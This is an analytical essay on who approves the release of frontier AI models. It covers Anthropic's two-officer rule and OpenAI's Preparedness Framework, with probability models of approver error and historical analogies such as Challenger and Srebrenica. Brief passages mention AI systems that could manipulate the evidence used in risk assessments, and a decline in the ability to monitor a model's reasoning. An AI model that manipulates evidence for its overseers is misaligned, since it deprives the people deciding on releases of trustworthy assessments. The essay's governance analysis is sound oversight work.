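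The RSO's position is the least secure. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" but does not say who appoints or removes them. The chief executive would normally have that power unless the board has reserved it, and could then choose the only other person able to block an ordinary Risk Report.

Jared Kaplan took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, and both are co-founders. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary manager and can say no at less risk, but being one also ties the RSO to the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei among the seven initial members of the company through which the founders will vote as a group. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use those votes, the votes will generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.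 Anthropic has no comparable written rule for a deadlock between the RSO and the chief executive over a model.

The board is not fully separate from the chief executive either. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October the trust was responsible for filling four of the board's seven seats, one of those four was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. The board's vote on a Risk Report could therefore have split 3–3, leaving the decision to Amodei, who would already have approved the report as one of the two officers. The trust can prevent this by filling the vacant seat.

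KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the committee that nominates directors. She also chairs the board. But the board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors whom the trust elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If that committee alone could appoint and dismiss the RSO, the two officers would be much more independent of each other.

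The trust is the most independent of the four, because Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company. However, its veto comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and according to Popular AI, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy under the share filing. The board could remove the veto without the trust's consent, because it only has to consult the trust before approving a policy change proposed by the chief executive and the RSO. The trust could respond by replacing the directors it elects. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so its veto depends on their support.

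### When two approvers think alike

The 4% figure for two approvers assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that with probability c they share a single judgment, which is wrong as often as either would be alone, and that otherwise they judge independently. If u is the chance that an approver accepts an unsafe model, then:

P(wrong release) = c × u + (1 − c) × u²

With u = 0.2 and c = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12. Sharing a judgment half the time triples wrong releases, from 4% to 12%. Wrong holds fall from 36% to 28%, because approvers who think alike disagree less often about safe models too. The table uses the same costs and the same 5% share of unsafe models as before.

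| How often the two share a judgment | Wrong release | Wrong hold | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 36% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| A quarter of the time | 8% | 32% | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Half the time | 12% | 28% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Always | 20% | 20% | 1.19 | 0.29 |

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, dependence between the two approvers makes the rule much worse. Once they share a judgment more than about 63% of the time, the company would do better never to release anything. If a wrong release is only 10 times as bad, dependence helps slightly, but only because one approver is better than two independent ones in that case.

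Adding approvers helps little. Suppose a release needs four approvals, as some of Anthropic's decisions do, and all four approvers share one judgment half the time. Compared with two approvers, wrong releases fall only from 12% to 10%, while wrong holds rise from 28% to 40%. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, the loss is 0.88, slightly worse than with two approvers. If there were still two approvers but they shared a judgment only a quarter of the time, the loss would fall to 0.70. A developer whose two approvers think alike should therefore make them more independent before adding more people who think like them. To estimate c, it would need a record of their separate judgments on many models, and few developers have released enough models for that.

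Approvers think alike partly because they read the same evidence, as Anthropic's two officers do when they receive the same Risk Report. This problem could get worse as AI does more of the work of assessing risk. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. External reviewers can provide a separate check, but they have 30 days to comment, and the policy does not yet require the board and the trust to wait for their comments.

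An RSO who reports to the chief executive may hesitate to block a launch that the chief executive has promised to customers. The problem is smaller if the board sets the RSO's pay and must approve any dismissal.

Both officers own shares in the company, which gives them the same reason to approve a release they should refuse. KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, so a delay that lowered it by 1% would cost shareholders $15 billion in total. The formula allows for approvers who are wrong together, but it keeps each person's error rate at 20%. A financial interest in releasing could also raise that rate, which would make wrong releases more common than the table shows.

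Approvers can also defer to each other. Suppose the RSO accepted the chief executive's view half the time and judged independently the other half. The rate of wrong releases would again be 12%. It would be the same if the RSO deferred only when the chief executive wanted to release, because a no from the chief executive blocks the release anyway. Both might also take less care because each expects the other to catch mistakes. If that raised each approver's chance of accepting an unsafe model from 20% to 30%, and they still shared a judgment half the time, the rate of wrong releases would rise to 19.5%, almost the same as the 20% for a single careful approver.

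### Three officials and a waiver

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires named officials to approve some autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the January 2023 version, three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military can field the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including certain human-supervised defenses against sudden missile attacks on bases and ships.

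These officials have more clearly separate jobs than Anthropic's two officers. One is responsible for policy, one for the technology or its purchase, and one brings a military view. The separate rounds also mean that officials who approve building a weapon must still decide whether to approve its use, whereas Anthropic's officers can settle development and deployment plans using the same Risk Report. But the approvers are not fully independent, because the president nominates all of them and the under secretaries work for the secretary of defense.

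The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver replaces three approvals with one person's decision, so a few waivers can account for most of the risk. Suppose three independent approvers would wrongly accept 0.8% of unsafe systems, as in the earlier example, and the deputy secretary would wrongly accept 20%. If one system in ten gets a waiver, the overall error rate rises to 2.7%, and waivers cause almost three-quarters of the errors.

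A written waiver still has an advantage over none, because it states in advance who may skip the review and on what grounds. Anthropic's policy has no emergency waiver for its two officers. If the company urgently needed to release something while one of them was unreachable, it would have to wait, improvise or break its own rule.

### The dual key in Bosnia

Giving two parties a veto can also prevent urgent action. During the war in Bosnia, NATO aircraft could attack Bosnian Serb forces to protect UN peacekeepers or the UN's "safe areas" only if both the UN and NATO agreed, an arrangement called the *dual key*. In early 1994 the UN secretary-general gave a civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi, the power to approve close air support, meaning strikes to defend peacekeepers under attack. That March, French peacekeepers under fire near Bihać asked for this support, but the UN took so long to approve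 it that the aircraft never attacked.

The worst failure came at Srebrenica in July 1995. As Bosnian Serb forces advanced on the town, Dutch peacekeepers asked several times for air support. Their requests went through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, where commanders rejected or delayed them. NATO aircraft dropped bombs on the afternoon of July 11, when the town was already falling. The airstrikes stopped after Bosnian Serb forces threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured. Over the following days, those forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

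According to the UN secretary-general's 1999 report on Srebrenica, UN officials were so reluctant to allow bombing because they feared that the Serbs would see the UN as having entered the war, that they would lose control of the bombing once it began, and that Serb forces would take revenge on peacekeepers. These were serious reasons, but most of the harm from the hold fell on the people in the town, who had no say in it.

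The dual key was only one of the causes. The Dutch force was small and lightly armed, and earlier strikes might not have saved the town. Much of the delay also arose within the UN, whose single key in practice required several people in turn to approve a request. If four people in turn each approve 80% of the justified requests that reach them, only 41% of such requests get through.

The UN and NATO fixed the problem without abolishing the dual key. After a conference in London in late July, the UN moved its key from Akashi to its military commander, General Bernard Janvier, and NATO planned in advance how it would respond to further attacks on the safe areas. On August 28 a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo killed 43 people. General Rupert Smith, who held the UN key while Janvier was away, and Admiral Leighton Smith, NATO's commander in the region, both agreed to air strikes. The bombing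 began on August 30.

Defenders of two-key approval can reply that the vetoes did so much harm in Bosnia because of what happened by default. When the UN and NATO failed to agree, the aircraft stayed away and the attack on the ground continued. A new AI model whose two approvers disagree usually stays on the developer's computers, where it can do much less harm than in public use. The reply seems right for most first releases, though less so if the model would have prevented serious harm, for example by helping defend hospitals against cyberattacks.

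The reply is much weaker for models already in use. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover such models, and if its two officers cannot agree that a model's assessment is adequate, the model stays on the market unless someone decides to withdraw it. Suppose instead that a developer has retrained a widely used model to remove a dangerous flaw. Requiring two independent approvers to agree would block a sound fix 36% of the time, leaving users with the flawed version. Letting either approver release the fix alone would cut that to 4% but let through more bad fixes. That may be acceptable if a bad fix would be no more dangerous than the model it replaces.

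## Setting the outcome when agreement fails

In Bosnia, the aircraft stayed away when the approvers disagreed. A developer has more options when its approvers disagree, and its choice of default outcome will decide many cases. Two independent approvers who are each wrong 20% of the time will disagree on 32% of safe models and 32% of unsafe ones (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

### The possible defaults

Under a hold default, a model stays unreleased until enough approvers agree to release it, whereas under a release default it is released unless enough of them object. A developer can also default to leaving access to the model unchanged. For a new model, this is the same as a hold. If a few hundred outside testers already have the model, they keep it and nobody else gets it. A model already on sale stays on sale.

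A deadline default holds the model for a fixed time, then releases it if the approvers have not decided. A government review period that runs out can work the same way. With a deadline, it matters whether an approver's silence counts as a yes or a no. Suppose two approvers must both agree, and each misses the deadline 10% of the time. If silence counts as a yes, they release 7.8% of unsafe models, about twice the 4% they would release if they always answered. If silence counts as a no, they release only 3.2% but hold back 48% of safe models instead of 36%.

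Disagreement can also lead to a limited release, for example to vetted customers or with the riskiest functions switched off. An approver who thinks the model could help someone build a weapon may not see this as a compromise, since a single bad customer would be enough.

### What a split reveals

The right default depends partly on how dangerous a model is likely to be once its approvers have split. With u and s again standing for the chances that an approver accepts an unsafe and a safe model, a 1–1 split changes the odds that the model is unsafe as follows:

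odds after the split = odds before × [u × (1 − u)] / [s × (1 − s)]

If approvers are equally good at spotting safe and unsafe models, s equals 1 − u and the fraction is 1. The yes and the no cancel out, so a model with a 5% chance of being unsafe before the vote still has a 5% chance afterward. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, the expected loss is 5 for releasing the model and 0.95 for holding it, the same as if nobody had reviewed it.

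If a new model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the odds that it is safe are 19 to 1, so releasing it is the better choice if a wrong release is less than 19 times as bad as wrongly holding a safe model. For a small update with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe, the threshold is 999 times. A developer could therefore reasonably hold new models after a tied vote but release minor updates.

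The votes no longer cancel out if approvers recognize safe models better than unsafe ones. If they pass 95% of safe models but catch only 60% of unsafe ones, u is 0.4, s is 0.95 and the fraction is about 5. A 1–1 split then raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 5% to about 21%, and holding is better even if a wrong release is only four times as bad as a wrong hold.

Very cautious approvers have the opposite effect. If they catch 95% of unsafe models but pass only 60% of safe ones, a split vote lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 5% to 1%, because they often object to safe models but rarely approve unsafe ones. A developer that knows which kind of approver it has can choose the default outcome for split votes accordingly.

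Approvers can also split because they weigh the two errors differently. Suppose two approvers see the same evidence and judge the risk the same way, but one thinks a wrong release is 10 times as bad as a wrong hold and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad. They will split only if the odds of safety are between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, or a chance of danger between about 1% and 9%. More testing would end the split only if it moved the odds outside that range. Otherwise, the default outcome settles their disagreement about values.

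### Comparing the defaults

The table gives the expected loss after a 1–1 split between equally good approvers, when the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Under the table's assumptions, a limited release does 10% of the harm of a full one and brings 40% of the benefit. The loss from a wrong hold is 1 if it lasts a year and a twelfth if it lasts a month. The last row is for a rule that adds two new checks, each independent and wrong 20% of the time, and releases the model only if it passes both.

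| What happens after the split | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 30 | Loss if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for a year | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Release at once | 5.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Release after a month, with no new evidence | 5.08 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Limited release | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Hold for a month, then two new checks | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Holding the model for a month and running new checks has the lowest loss in every column. If no new checks are possible, the best choice is a hold when a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, a limited release at 30 times, and a full release at 10 times. Releasing the model at a one-month deadline without new evidence is worse than releasing it immediately, because users wait and the model is no safer. The result in the last row depends on finding checks that would not repeat the first approvers' mistakes.

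With four approvers who are each wrong 20% of the time, ties are less common, occurring on 15.4% of models, but the default still makes a large difference. If a tied vote blocks release, the panel wrongly releases 2.7% of unsafe models and wrongly holds 18.1% of safe ones. If a tied vote allows release, it wrongly releases 18.1% of unsafe models and holds 2.7% of safe ones.

With the usual 5% share of unsafe models, holding the model after a tied vote gives an average loss of 0.31 at a ratio of 100, compared with 0.93 for releasing it. At a ratio of 10, the average loss is 0.19 for holding and 0.12 for releasing.

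The case for holding is much stronger if the four approvers are the lenient ones who pass 95% of safe models and catch 60% of unsafe ones. They split 2–2 on only 1.4% of safe models but on 35% of unsafe ones. A tie therefore raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 5% to 57%, and holding on ties would hold back few safe models.

### How the wording of the motion sets the default

A tied motion fails, so if a committee votes on whether to block something, a tie lets it go ahead.

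*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes committees with the power to stop military and other abusive uses of AI research. Its sample charter for a university has eight members with equal votes: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any member can start a veto, as can other faculty and outside community representatives, and the committee then has 30 days to deliberate. A veto requires five of the eight votes, so a 4–4 tie lets the work proceed.

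If each member is wrong 20% of the time, this charter lets through 5.6% of dangerous projects and blocks 1.0% of safe ones. Requiring five votes to approve a project would instead let through 1.0% of dangerous projects and block 5.6% of safe ones. Absences also make the default outcome more likely. With two members missing, a veto needs five of the remaining six votes, and the chance of letting through a dangerous project rises to 34%.

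One precedent that Sahoo and colleagues cite has the opposite default. Medical researchers in the US cannot begin a study covered by the federal rules until an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, approves it. If the board cannot agree, the study cannot begin.

One argument for the charter's tilt against vetoes is the paper's warning that governments could capture a veto committee and use it to suppress research into their own wrongdoing. The charter lets researchers appeal against a veto and has the committee review every veto each year, but it offers no appeal to people who wanted a veto and narrowly failed to get one. A developer that copied these rules for deciding whether to release a dangerous model would favor release in doubtful cases.

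### A tie that changed an electricity market

At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity sales between US states, a proposal takes effect by default after a deadline. In 2021 this default decided a dispute over PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid for about fifty million people in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to supply electricity in later years. In 2019 FERC had ordered minimum bids for plants with state subsidies, which could price those plants out of the auctions.

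On July 30, 2021, PJM filed a much narrower rule to replace the one FERC had imposed by a vote of two to one. According to Utility Dive, the new rule would let subsidized wind farms and nuclear plants take part without the threat of PJM raising their bids. FERC had 60 days to respond. One of its five seats was empty, and FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) explains that it did not act because the commissioners were "divided two against two" on whether the change was lawful. The new rule took effect on September 29 without majority approval.

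The default follows from the division of powers in the Federal Power Act. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained in 2023 that a utility has the right to propose new rates and terms, and FERC's role is mostly to react. FERC can also order a change later if a majority finds that an existing rate is unjust. Letting a proposal go ahead by default is therefore easier to defend for utility rates than for an AI model whose weights outsiders could copy.

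The empty seat also mattered. Canary Media's *Clean energy gets a boost from FERC decision on controversial Trump-era rule* reported that the commission might soon have a three-Democrat majority, since President Biden had just made a nomination. The Democratic chair, Richard Glick, had long opposed the old rule, so a full commission might well have approved PJM's change anyway. But PJM had an auction due on December 1, which it had asked to postpone to late January. If a tied vote had left the old rule in place, that rule might have governed the auction. RTO Insider reported that a new electricity market in the Southeast also went ahead after an even split at FERC.

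Until 2018, nobody could effectively challenge such an outcome in court. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a deadlock was not a decision by FERC, so judges had nothing to review. Congress responded with a law that treats a 2–2 deadlock as an order accepting the change for the purposes of rehearing and court review, and requires each commissioner to explain their view in writing.

Power companies that opposed PJM's rule argued that a deadlocked commission has no reasons of its own, so a court would always have to strike down the result. The Third Circuit rejected this because it would have let any opponent cancel a change that the law allows to take effect. The judges applied the same standard they would apply to a majority decision and considered all four commissioners' statements. They upheld the rule because they found good enough reasons in the two supporters' 86-page joint statement.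 In October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Ohio's utility regulators, who had objected to automatic deference to 2–2 outcomes (Farah, 2024, *Supreme Court denies case seeking to rein in FERC*).

Whether a tied vote counts as approval or rejection, AI developers could require every approver to explain their vote in writing. A board or regulator can then check later whether the tie rule produced a sensible result. Without written reasons, a model can be released on a tie that counts as approval, and nobody has to defend the release.

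### Who had to prove what before Challenger

A default can also change during a meeting without anyone rewriting a rule, as happened on January 27, 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's procedure put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. Each contractor had to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, and managers at several levels then had to endorse the certification. The account below comes from the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which questioned the people involved.

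Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and make them seal too slowly. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and the engineers recommended not launching below that. Their program manager, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so in practice Thiokol had vetoed the launch.

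NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules, and that a 53-degree limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

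Lund later explained to the commission why he had changed his mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol's people were used to proving the opposite to NASA, that a launch was safe. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

The reversal mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Soot had leaked past O-rings on the 53-degree flight, but some had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Suppose a manager thought there was a 20% chance that the joint would fail. Under NASA's usual burden of proof, this manager would stop the launch, because the risk is far too high to certify it as safe. The same manager would allow it under the reversed burden, because a 20% chance is far too low to prove that the joint would fail.

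The change in the burden of proof may not explain the whole decision. Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and the managers had discussed tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Still, Lund's testimony is strong evidence because he was explaining his own change of mind in a way that did not flatter him.

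At the end of the call, Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall center, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody answered, so the split stayed hidden. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy phoned a more senior manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters, but he did not mention the long argument about the O-rings. The next morning a booster joint failed and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

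An AI developer that holds a release by default on a tie could still make the same mistake if the chair asks safety staff to prove that the model is dangerous. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, so staff will often be unable to prove a danger that is real. A developer could reduce this risk by setting the question in advance, such as "Does the evidence show that this model is safe enough to release?", and recording each approver's answer by name. Asking for objections at the end of a meeting is a poor substitute, because silence then counts as approval.

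### The case against always holding

If any disagreement blocks a release, approvers with different priorities can end up blocking nearly everything. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a test in which six AI evaluators had different priorities, such as efficiency, simplicity and rigorous proof. They judged six designs for networks of computers that must agree even when some of them are faulty. All six designs met the study's basic requirements. When any evaluator could veto a design, none passed, because evaluators objected to the proofs of efficient designs and the inefficiency of designs with clear proofs. All six passed when the evaluators' scores were averaged instead.

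The evaluators also devised a rule between these extremes. It allowed several rounds of discussion, counted only objections that identified a specific technical fault, and rejected a design if the evaluators had not accepted it by the last round. Two designs passed, and a third passed after the evaluators adjusted the rule. The researchers ran each rule only once and did not measure which designs would have worked best, so the study does not establish that the vetoes were mistakes. But it suggests that a default of rejection does less harm when approvers can resolve their objections first.

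Another argument for release is that a rival may release a similar model anyway. Sahoo and colleagues make a related point that institutions that turn down military funding bear the cost while less restrained competitors gain. Suppose that one release is enough to do all the harm and that a rival will release an equally dangerous model with probability r. With a 5% chance of danger and a ratio of 100, releasing now adds an expected loss of 5 × (1 − r), against 0.95 for holding. Holding is better unless r is above 81%. The developer would need to be fairly confident that its rival will release such a model, and its staff have a commercial reason to overestimate r.

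A hold default also gives anyone who wants a hold a reason to prevent agreement. Suppose a tie means a hold on the four-member panel, and one member always votes against release. Release then needs approval from all three other members, and wrong holds rise from 18% to 49%. The obstructive member doesn't have to persuade anyone, and could get the same result by staying away if the rule still requires three approvals.

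A release default creates the same incentive for the other side. If a tied vote means release and one member always votes yes, a single approval from the other three is enough, and 49% of unsafe models are released. At FERC, the two commissioners who supported PJM's rule could get it by letting the 60 days run out, without winning a third vote. Nothing in the record suggests that they sought a deadlock, but they had little reason to offer their opponents a compromise.

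A developer can make obstruction harder by requiring anyone who votes for a hold to name the fault they are worried about and the evidence that would change their mind. The developer would then run tests to get that evidence, and the approvers would vote again on a fixed date. The tests would address a real concern, but an objector who was only stalling would have to give a new reason in front of colleagues who had read the old one.

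## Giving a chair, an executive or a higher body the last word

New tests can resolve a split among approvers, but sometimes the approvers remain divided after seeing the results. Many organizations then let one person or body decide, by giving the chair a casting vote, naming a final decider or escalating the decision to a higher body.

The three devices differ most when the vote is lopsided. If a panel votes 3–1 to hold a model, a chair with a casting vote cannot change the result, but a final decider can release the model anyway. Under an escalation rule, a higher body can change the result only if the rule allows a 3–1 vote to be escalated.

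### The casting vote

Suppose the chair of a four-member panel votes with everyone else and then breaks any tie the same way. A release that the chair supports needs only one more vote, while a release that the chair opposes needs all three of the others. If the other three each approve 20% of unsafe models and the chair approves a share c of them:

P(wrong release) = c × (1 − 0.8³) + (1 − c) × 0.2³ = 0.488 × c + 0.008 × (1 − c)

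| Unsafe models the chair approves | Wrong release if the chair breaks ties | Wrong release if a tie means hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 24.8% | 5.6% |

The choice of chair affects wrong releases more than whether the chair has a casting vote. Replacing a careful chair with a careless one (top row to bottom row) adds 19 percentage points to wrong releases, while taking the casting vote away from an average chair removes about 8. The chair also has three times as much effect as any other member. If the chair's rate of approving unsafe models rises from 20% to 50%, wrong releases rise by 14.4 points, compared with 4.8 for the same increase in another member's rate.

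If the chair is no more accurate than the other members, a panel of four in which the chair breaks ties is no more accurate than a panel of three. It wrongly releases 10.4% of unsafe models, the same rate as a simple majority of three, because in a 2–2 tie the chair is as likely to be on the wrong side as on the right one. A separate chair who votes only on ties would do better, because the panel would then work like a majority of five and wrongly release 5.8% of unsafe models.

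If, as usual, 5% of models are unsafe, and a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, the average loss is 0.62 when an average chair breaks ties and 0.31 when a tie means hold. Holding on ties is still better with a chair who is wrong only 10% of the time about both safe and unsafe models, with a loss of 0.22 compared with 0.33 for the casting vote. If a wrong release is only 10 times as bad as a wrong hold, giving this better chair a casting vote leads to a loss of 0.08, slightly less than releasing on ties (0.09) and much less than holding on them (0.14). A casting vote therefore seems better suited to minor updates than to a new model that could be very dangerous.

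### What German boards do with a second vote

The supervisory boards of German companies with more than 2,000 employees have let the chair break ties since 1976. Employees' representatives fill half the seats on these boards, which appoint and oversee the managers. If a vote ties, the board votes again on the same question, and if that vote also ties, the chair gets a second vote. Electing a chair takes a two-thirds majority, but if no candidate reaches it, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair alone. They can therefore win any tie if they vote together.

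Chairs usually try to avoid using the second vote. In May 2024, Siegfried Russwurm, the chair of the industrial group thyssenkrupp, used it to approve the sale of a fifth of the company's steel business, and the employees' representatives objected strongly. A chair who wins this way still needs the employees' cooperation.

*Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that companies where employees had half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where they had a third. This suggests that the extra seats changed what companies did, even though the chair could use the second vote to outvote employees. It is less clear whether the change was harmful, since FitzRoy and Kraft (2005) found that equal representation slightly raised productivity.

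Safety staff on a release panel might gain some of the same bargaining power if the chair could overrule them only openly and after a second vote. They would probably gain less than German employees do, because no union or works council backs them.

Since 1951, Germany's coal and steel companies have instead had boards with an odd number of seats, and the extra seat goes to a neutral member whom both sides must accept. An AI developer could copy this by having its product and safety leaders agree on a tie-breaker before any dispute. Neither side could then easily install a chair like the one in the bottom row of the table.

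### Speaker Denison's rule

A convention can also keep the chair's own opinion from deciding a casting vote. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons votes only to break ties, and follows principles that go back to John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872. If further debate is possible, the Speaker votes to allow it. Otherwise, the Speaker votes against a proposed change, because a change should have a majority behind it.

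In April 2019, members of parliament tied 310–310 on whether to hold another round of votes on alternatives for Brexit. Speaker John Bercow voted no, explaining that the chair should not create a majority that did not otherwise exist. Another round of votes could arguably have counted as further debate, so the convention leaves some room for judgment.

On a release panel, the equivalent rule would require the chair to break ties in favor of more tests while useful tests remain, and in favor of a hold once they run out. The chair would keep an ordinary vote but could no longer choose freely how to break a tie. The rule would help most when the chair is unreliable. If the chair approves half of all unsafe models, it cuts wrong releases from 24.8% to 5.6%, not counting the benefit of more tests.

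Speakers give up their party ties when they take the job, and they vote in front of the whole House. A company chair who reports to the chief executive has no such tradition, so the developer would have to write the rule down. It would also have to define "change", since a chair who always votes against change would keep a dangerous model on sale.

### OpenAI's final decider

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designate makes "all final decisions" inside the company, including whether to launch a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and its members, who serve one-year terms.

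Before a launch, staff send the group a report on what the model can do. If the group finds that the model has crossed a danger threshold, it also reviews a report on the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose better ones or a different kind of launch. The group also decides a few matters itself, such as whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", which would settle a 3–3 split over what to recommend. Nothing limits this power to ties, so the chair could apparently send the chief executive a recommendation that most of the group opposes. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but not the vote count or the minority's view.

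A chief executive who receives only the word "deploy" cannot tell a 3–3 split from a 6–0 vote, and the difference could matter a great deal. Suppose six members each judge independently and are wrong 20% of the time, and a new model has a 5% chance of being unsafe. After a 3–3 split, the odds that the model is safe are still 19 to 1, but after a 6–0 vote they are almost 78,000 to 1. Real members share evidence, so the true gap would be smaller.

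The chief executive can also decide without the group taking part. The appendix explains that the group therefore has no ability to "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. This worry is reasonable, because an advisory group that had to report before every launch could hold back a safe model or an urgent security fix by never finishing its review. It is also clearer whom to blame when one person decides, since the members of a panel can blame each other.

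But OpenAI could prevent obstruction without giving the chief executive so much power. It could give the group a deadline and let the chief executive act alone only if the group missed it. That would stop the group from stalling without letting the chief executive skip it or overrule an objection that arrived on time.

The argument against concentrated control is that the chief executive is probably under more pressure to launch than anyone else in the company, because they have promised products to customers and growth to investors. The advisers also depend on the chief executive. A member who often recommends holding back a model may not get another one-year term, and the other members will notice.

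Advice also prevents mistakes only to the extent that the decider follows it. Suppose a majority of five advisers would recommend releasing 5.8% of unsafe models. If the chief executive follows every recommendation to release but overrules one in twenty recommendations to hold, and the models released this way are no safer than the others the advisers would hold, the share of unsafe models released rises to 10.5%. A chief executive who ignores the advisers completely has a single person's error rate, which is 20% in these examples.

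An intermediate rule would let the chief executive overrule the group but require a written reason, which would go to the board with the vote count before the launch. The chief executive would still have the last word inside the company.

### Whether OpenAI has changed its rules

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found in September 2026 that the company had not updated the framework since, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The rewrite planned in August is meant to cover new safeguards for training as well as deployment, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

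OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, before publishing a new version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, including a decline in the company's ability to monitor the model's reasoning. The list omits who approved the release and whether the advisers agreed.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run and that each be able to veto it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines. The examples were a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. As of September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

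This is almost the opposite of Appendix B, where nobody below the board can stop the chief executive. The guidelines cover training runs, and OpenAI expects them to change. If OpenAI used the same rule for releases, each model would need three approvals out of three, which would hold back almost half of safe models at the usual error rates. IT之家 also reported that OpenAI wants the research managers who run the training to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which may make them more careful about approving a run.

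### The committee above the chief executive

OpenAI's board can overrule its chief executive. Under Appendix B, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024 and gave it the power, along with the full board, to delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). OpenAI (2025) described the same power in an update for the Paris AI summit that February.

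Two state attorneys general secured stronger terms when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The restructuring left a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit company that develops the models. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

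Delaware's attorney general also recognized the committee's power to stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board from October 2026.

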